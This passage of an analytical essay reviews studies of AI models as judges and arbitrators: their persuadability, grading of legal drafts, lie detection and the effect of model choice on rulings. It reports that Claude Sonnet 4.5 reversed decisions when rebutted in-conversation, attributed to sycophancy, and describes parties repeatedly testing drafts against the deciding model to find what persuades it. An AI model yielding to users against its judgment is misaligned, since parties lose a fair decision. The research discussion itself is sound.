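| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
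| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano was among the hardest judges to persuade, probably because it could barely distinguish the arguments. Its verdict changed with the order of the arguments about as often as if it were choosing at random, and an argument for one side usually persuaded it. The three large models at the top of the table were rarely persuaded by an argument for one side, so their resistance seems more likely to reflect a settled judgment of the case.

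Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to that decision in the same conversation, compared with 11% when it came in a new prompt. We would expect the opposite from a model that defends its own work. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

Judges should be somewhat persuadable, since the right to be heard means little otherwise. It is hard to say how much is too much, because human judges didn't decide the same cases from the same arguments. But a 90% win rate in cases that divided appeal judges means that the advocate can matter more to some AI judges than anything else in the case file.

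### Legal content and rhetorical form

An advocate can win by making better arguments or by presenting the same arguments better. In half of the trials, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case to separate these two effects. If weak advocates lose because they miss good arguments, the summary should help them catch up. It narrowed the gap between weak and strong advocates for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

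In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against itself, with only one side given the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Legal content therefore has some effect, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between advocates. With DeepSeek as the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 90% of the time without the summaries and 91% with them.

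What is left isn't necessarily empty rhetoric, because two advocates can cite the same precedent and one can apply it more carefully. GPT-5.1 also chose different arguments. It relied mainly on the purpose of the law in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three, and judges tended to side with submissions that relied mainly on the law's wording. (This may partly reflect the cases, since advocates tend to turn to purpose when the wording is against them.)

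The judges also differed in whether they favored more or fewer points. Gemini 3 Pro sided with the advocate who made fewer separate points in 55% to 57% of cases, while the Qwen judges sided with the one who made more in 55% to 59%. A lawyer who knew which model would decide a case could adjust the number of points to suit it.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and, like the AI judges, ranked GPT-5.1 first. The AI judges, including two other OpenAI models, consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. This difference would be expected if the models shared a taste that people don't. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, little more than chance, so their verdicts are an unreliable standard.

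### Marking legal judgments

An AI judge that responds to form may also overlook legal errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked these judgments, and GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

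| Writer | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of the law (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee found that the models had cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist, and that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem the case didn't contain. One member said its judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." GPT-4o and the committee nearly agreed about the language of the two better judgments, giving it 8 and 7 points out of 10, but they disagreed about the law.

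GPT-4o put Claude slightly ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, so this doesn't look like family preference. It could be a preference for model-written text, but GPT-4o graded no human candidates' judgments, so it may be lenient with everyone or unable to spot the errors. Three scripts and one judge model from 2024 are a small basis for the paper's sweeping title. Still, a reviewer in arbitration who skims a fluent draft could make the same mistake.

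### Can models detect lies?

Programs that analyze the words of a statement detect lies better than people, who are right about 54% of the time. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 such programs and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Trained people who score a statement's content by hand, for instance by how much sensory detail it contains, reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which 25 years of better software have not raised.

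Language models that were only given a prompt did slightly worse than older statistical methods, while models trained further on labeled lies did slightly better. The review covers research only up to March 2025, so the much stronger models of 2026 could do better than all of these methods.

The 74.4% figure may overstate the programs' accuracy. Of the studies, 42% examined fake reviews, and only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on. When nine in ten statements were of one kind, the programs were right 84% of the time on average, less than the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

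In the earlier example of a court where 300 of 1,000 witnesses are lying, a program that recognized 74.4% of both lies and truths would flag 223 liars and 179 honest witnesses. About 55% of the witnesses it flagged would be lying, compared with 34% for an average human observer. The program is better, but its flag alone would hardly justify disbelieving a witness.

Some lies may be undetectable from text alone. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025), people wrote arguments in German or English for statements that they did or did not believe. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. Every kind of program tested, including GPT-4o, performed close to chance, although some of the same methods did well on older collections of lies. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that those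 collections contain accidental patterns that reveal which texts are lies. The result may be too pessimistic for testimony, however, because arguing for an assigned statement is closer to a lawyer's job than to a witness's lie about what happened.

### Why models believe what they read

With a simple prompt, the models in that study labeled most texts truthful. People have the same truth bias, but the models' explanations suggest that theirs came from often treating correct facts or personal opinions as signs of honesty, even though the prompt told them to consider the writer's intention rather than accuracy. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest that training models to be helpful makes them less inclined to question a writer's motives. Both habits would help a witness with a plausible false story.

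Changing the prompt can easily shift this bias. When asked to reason step by step, smaller models labeled too many texts deceptive instead, while larger ones mostly remained too trusting. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect from giving GPT-4o and Llama 3 different psychological theories. Truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what others tell them, generally made the models more trusting. A theory based on looking for checkable details made them more suspicious on four of five datasets. Whoever writes the prompt for an AI tribunal could therefore unintentionally change how many witnesses it believes.

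Video has not helped models detect lies much. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 121 clips from real trials and 320 laboratory videos in which people lied or told the truth about someone they knew. Two models that watched the video without a transcript were right 50% to 52% of the time. When they also had the transcript, they reached 64% on the trial clips but at most 53% on the laboratory videos. One video model described a woman as making minimal hand gestures when she was making complex ones.

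GPT-4o did better from transcripts alone after seeing some labeled examples, scoring 80% on the trial clips and 56% on the laboratory videos. The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because the trial clips' labels came mostly from the verdicts. A statement counted as a lie if the court found the defendant guilty. If the jury misjudged an honest witness, a program that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

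A transcript can still carry traces of a speaker's manner. The models sometimes cited "um" and "uh" as signs of lying, and Llama 3.1 judged 16 of the laboratory statements vague and called all of them deceptive, although 11 were true. A truthful witness who is nervous or speaking a second language may also hesitate and be vague. A statement tidied up by a chatbot lacks these marks, and *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's rewording often makes false statements look true to an automated lie detector.

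### Drafting with the model that decides

Suppose a builder drafts its claim with the same AI model that will decide the dispute, and the homeowner uses a different one. As with job applicants, the homeowner is at a disadvantage if AI judges favor text from their own model, but not if they favor model-written text in general. If they favor their own model's text, disclosing which model will decide the dispute would let the homeowner switch to it, and the two sides' advantages would roughly cancel out.

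A party with access to the deciding model can also test many drafts on it and file the one that wins. This would work even if the model did not prefer its own text, because the party would be searching for whatever persuades it. A tool like the Resolution Simulator would make such testing easy if it ran on the same system as the arbitrator, so there is a case for keeping the two separate.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a model that decides disputes favors a party that used the same model to draft its arguments. Suttle and Lillis's data would allow a first test, since three of their four advocates were also judges and every judge saw the same pairs of arguments. One could compare each advocate's win rate when the judge was the same model with its win rate before the other judges, much as Żatuchin did for the product descriptions. But the data cover only fifteen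 cases. The advocates also chose their own arguments, so a higher win rate could come from a shared view of the law as easily as from style.

A better test would start with disputes that human arbitrators have already decided. Lawyers would write a submission for each party, and several models would reword each submission without changing its facts, authorities or arguments. Other lawyers would check that the substance was unchanged. Each model would then decide every case with each combination of wordings, with the two parties' submissions presented in both orders. Including the lawyers' original versions would show whether the models favored model-written text in general.

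The researchers should also change one decisive fact in each case, such as whether the builder gave notice before the contract's deadline, and compare its effect with that of the wording. If changing the fact moved a party's win rate by 60 points and changing the wording moved it by 3, the preference would matter only in very close cases. If changing the wording moved it by 20 points, the preference would be a serious defect in an arbitrator.

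### Choosing the model

Two models can decide the same dispute differently even if neither favors a particular style of prose. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of the dispute-resolution company Kleros describe an experiment with 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Panels of crowdsourced jurors had originally decided the complaints. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' decisions.

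The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with its predecessor in 88 cases. Ten of the 11 changes favored the company, which left the customer with five wins. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 85 tries. Opus 4.8 was therefore much closer to ChatGPT than to the previous Claude, so a party can't rely on a developer's name to predict how a model will rule.

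Opus 4.8 seems to have applied a stricter burden of proof than Opus 4.7. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been inactive since 2022. Opus 4.7 judged the charge to be likely fraud. Opus 4.8 also rated the company's defense as weak but found that the customer hadn't proved the claim. Lawyers could defend either approach, and the human jurors weren't experts, so the experiment doesn't show which model was right. The choice of model matters because a company that writes the arbitration clause in its customer contracts could test several models on old complaints and name as arbitrator the one whose rulings favor it.

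The Wolters Kluwer article proposes lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, and a procedure for challenging them. It also proposes panels of several models, perhaps dozens, on the model of the large citizen juries of ancient Athens. Models are cheap enough to make this practical, and a large mixed panel would average out any one model's quirks. (Kleros already sells decisions by panels of jurors, so it has an interest in the idea.)

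Averaging across any panel of AI judges can't remove errors that the members share. Suppose each of nine models decides 30% of cases wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of a 99-model panel would almost never be wrong. But if two thirds of each model's errors come from a preference they all share, so that every model is wrong together in 20% of cases, the majority of nine will be wrong about 20% of the time, and adding more models can't lower that figure.

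In the 99 Lemon cases, a majority vote of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two Claude versions would have ruled for the customer between four and seven times, fewer than Opus 4.7 did alone. Two of these three models are closely related, and related models tend to favor similar text, so a fair panel would need to limit the number of models from one family. Drawing the panel at random for each case would make it harder to tailor a submission to one model, but would not protect against a style that all the models favor.
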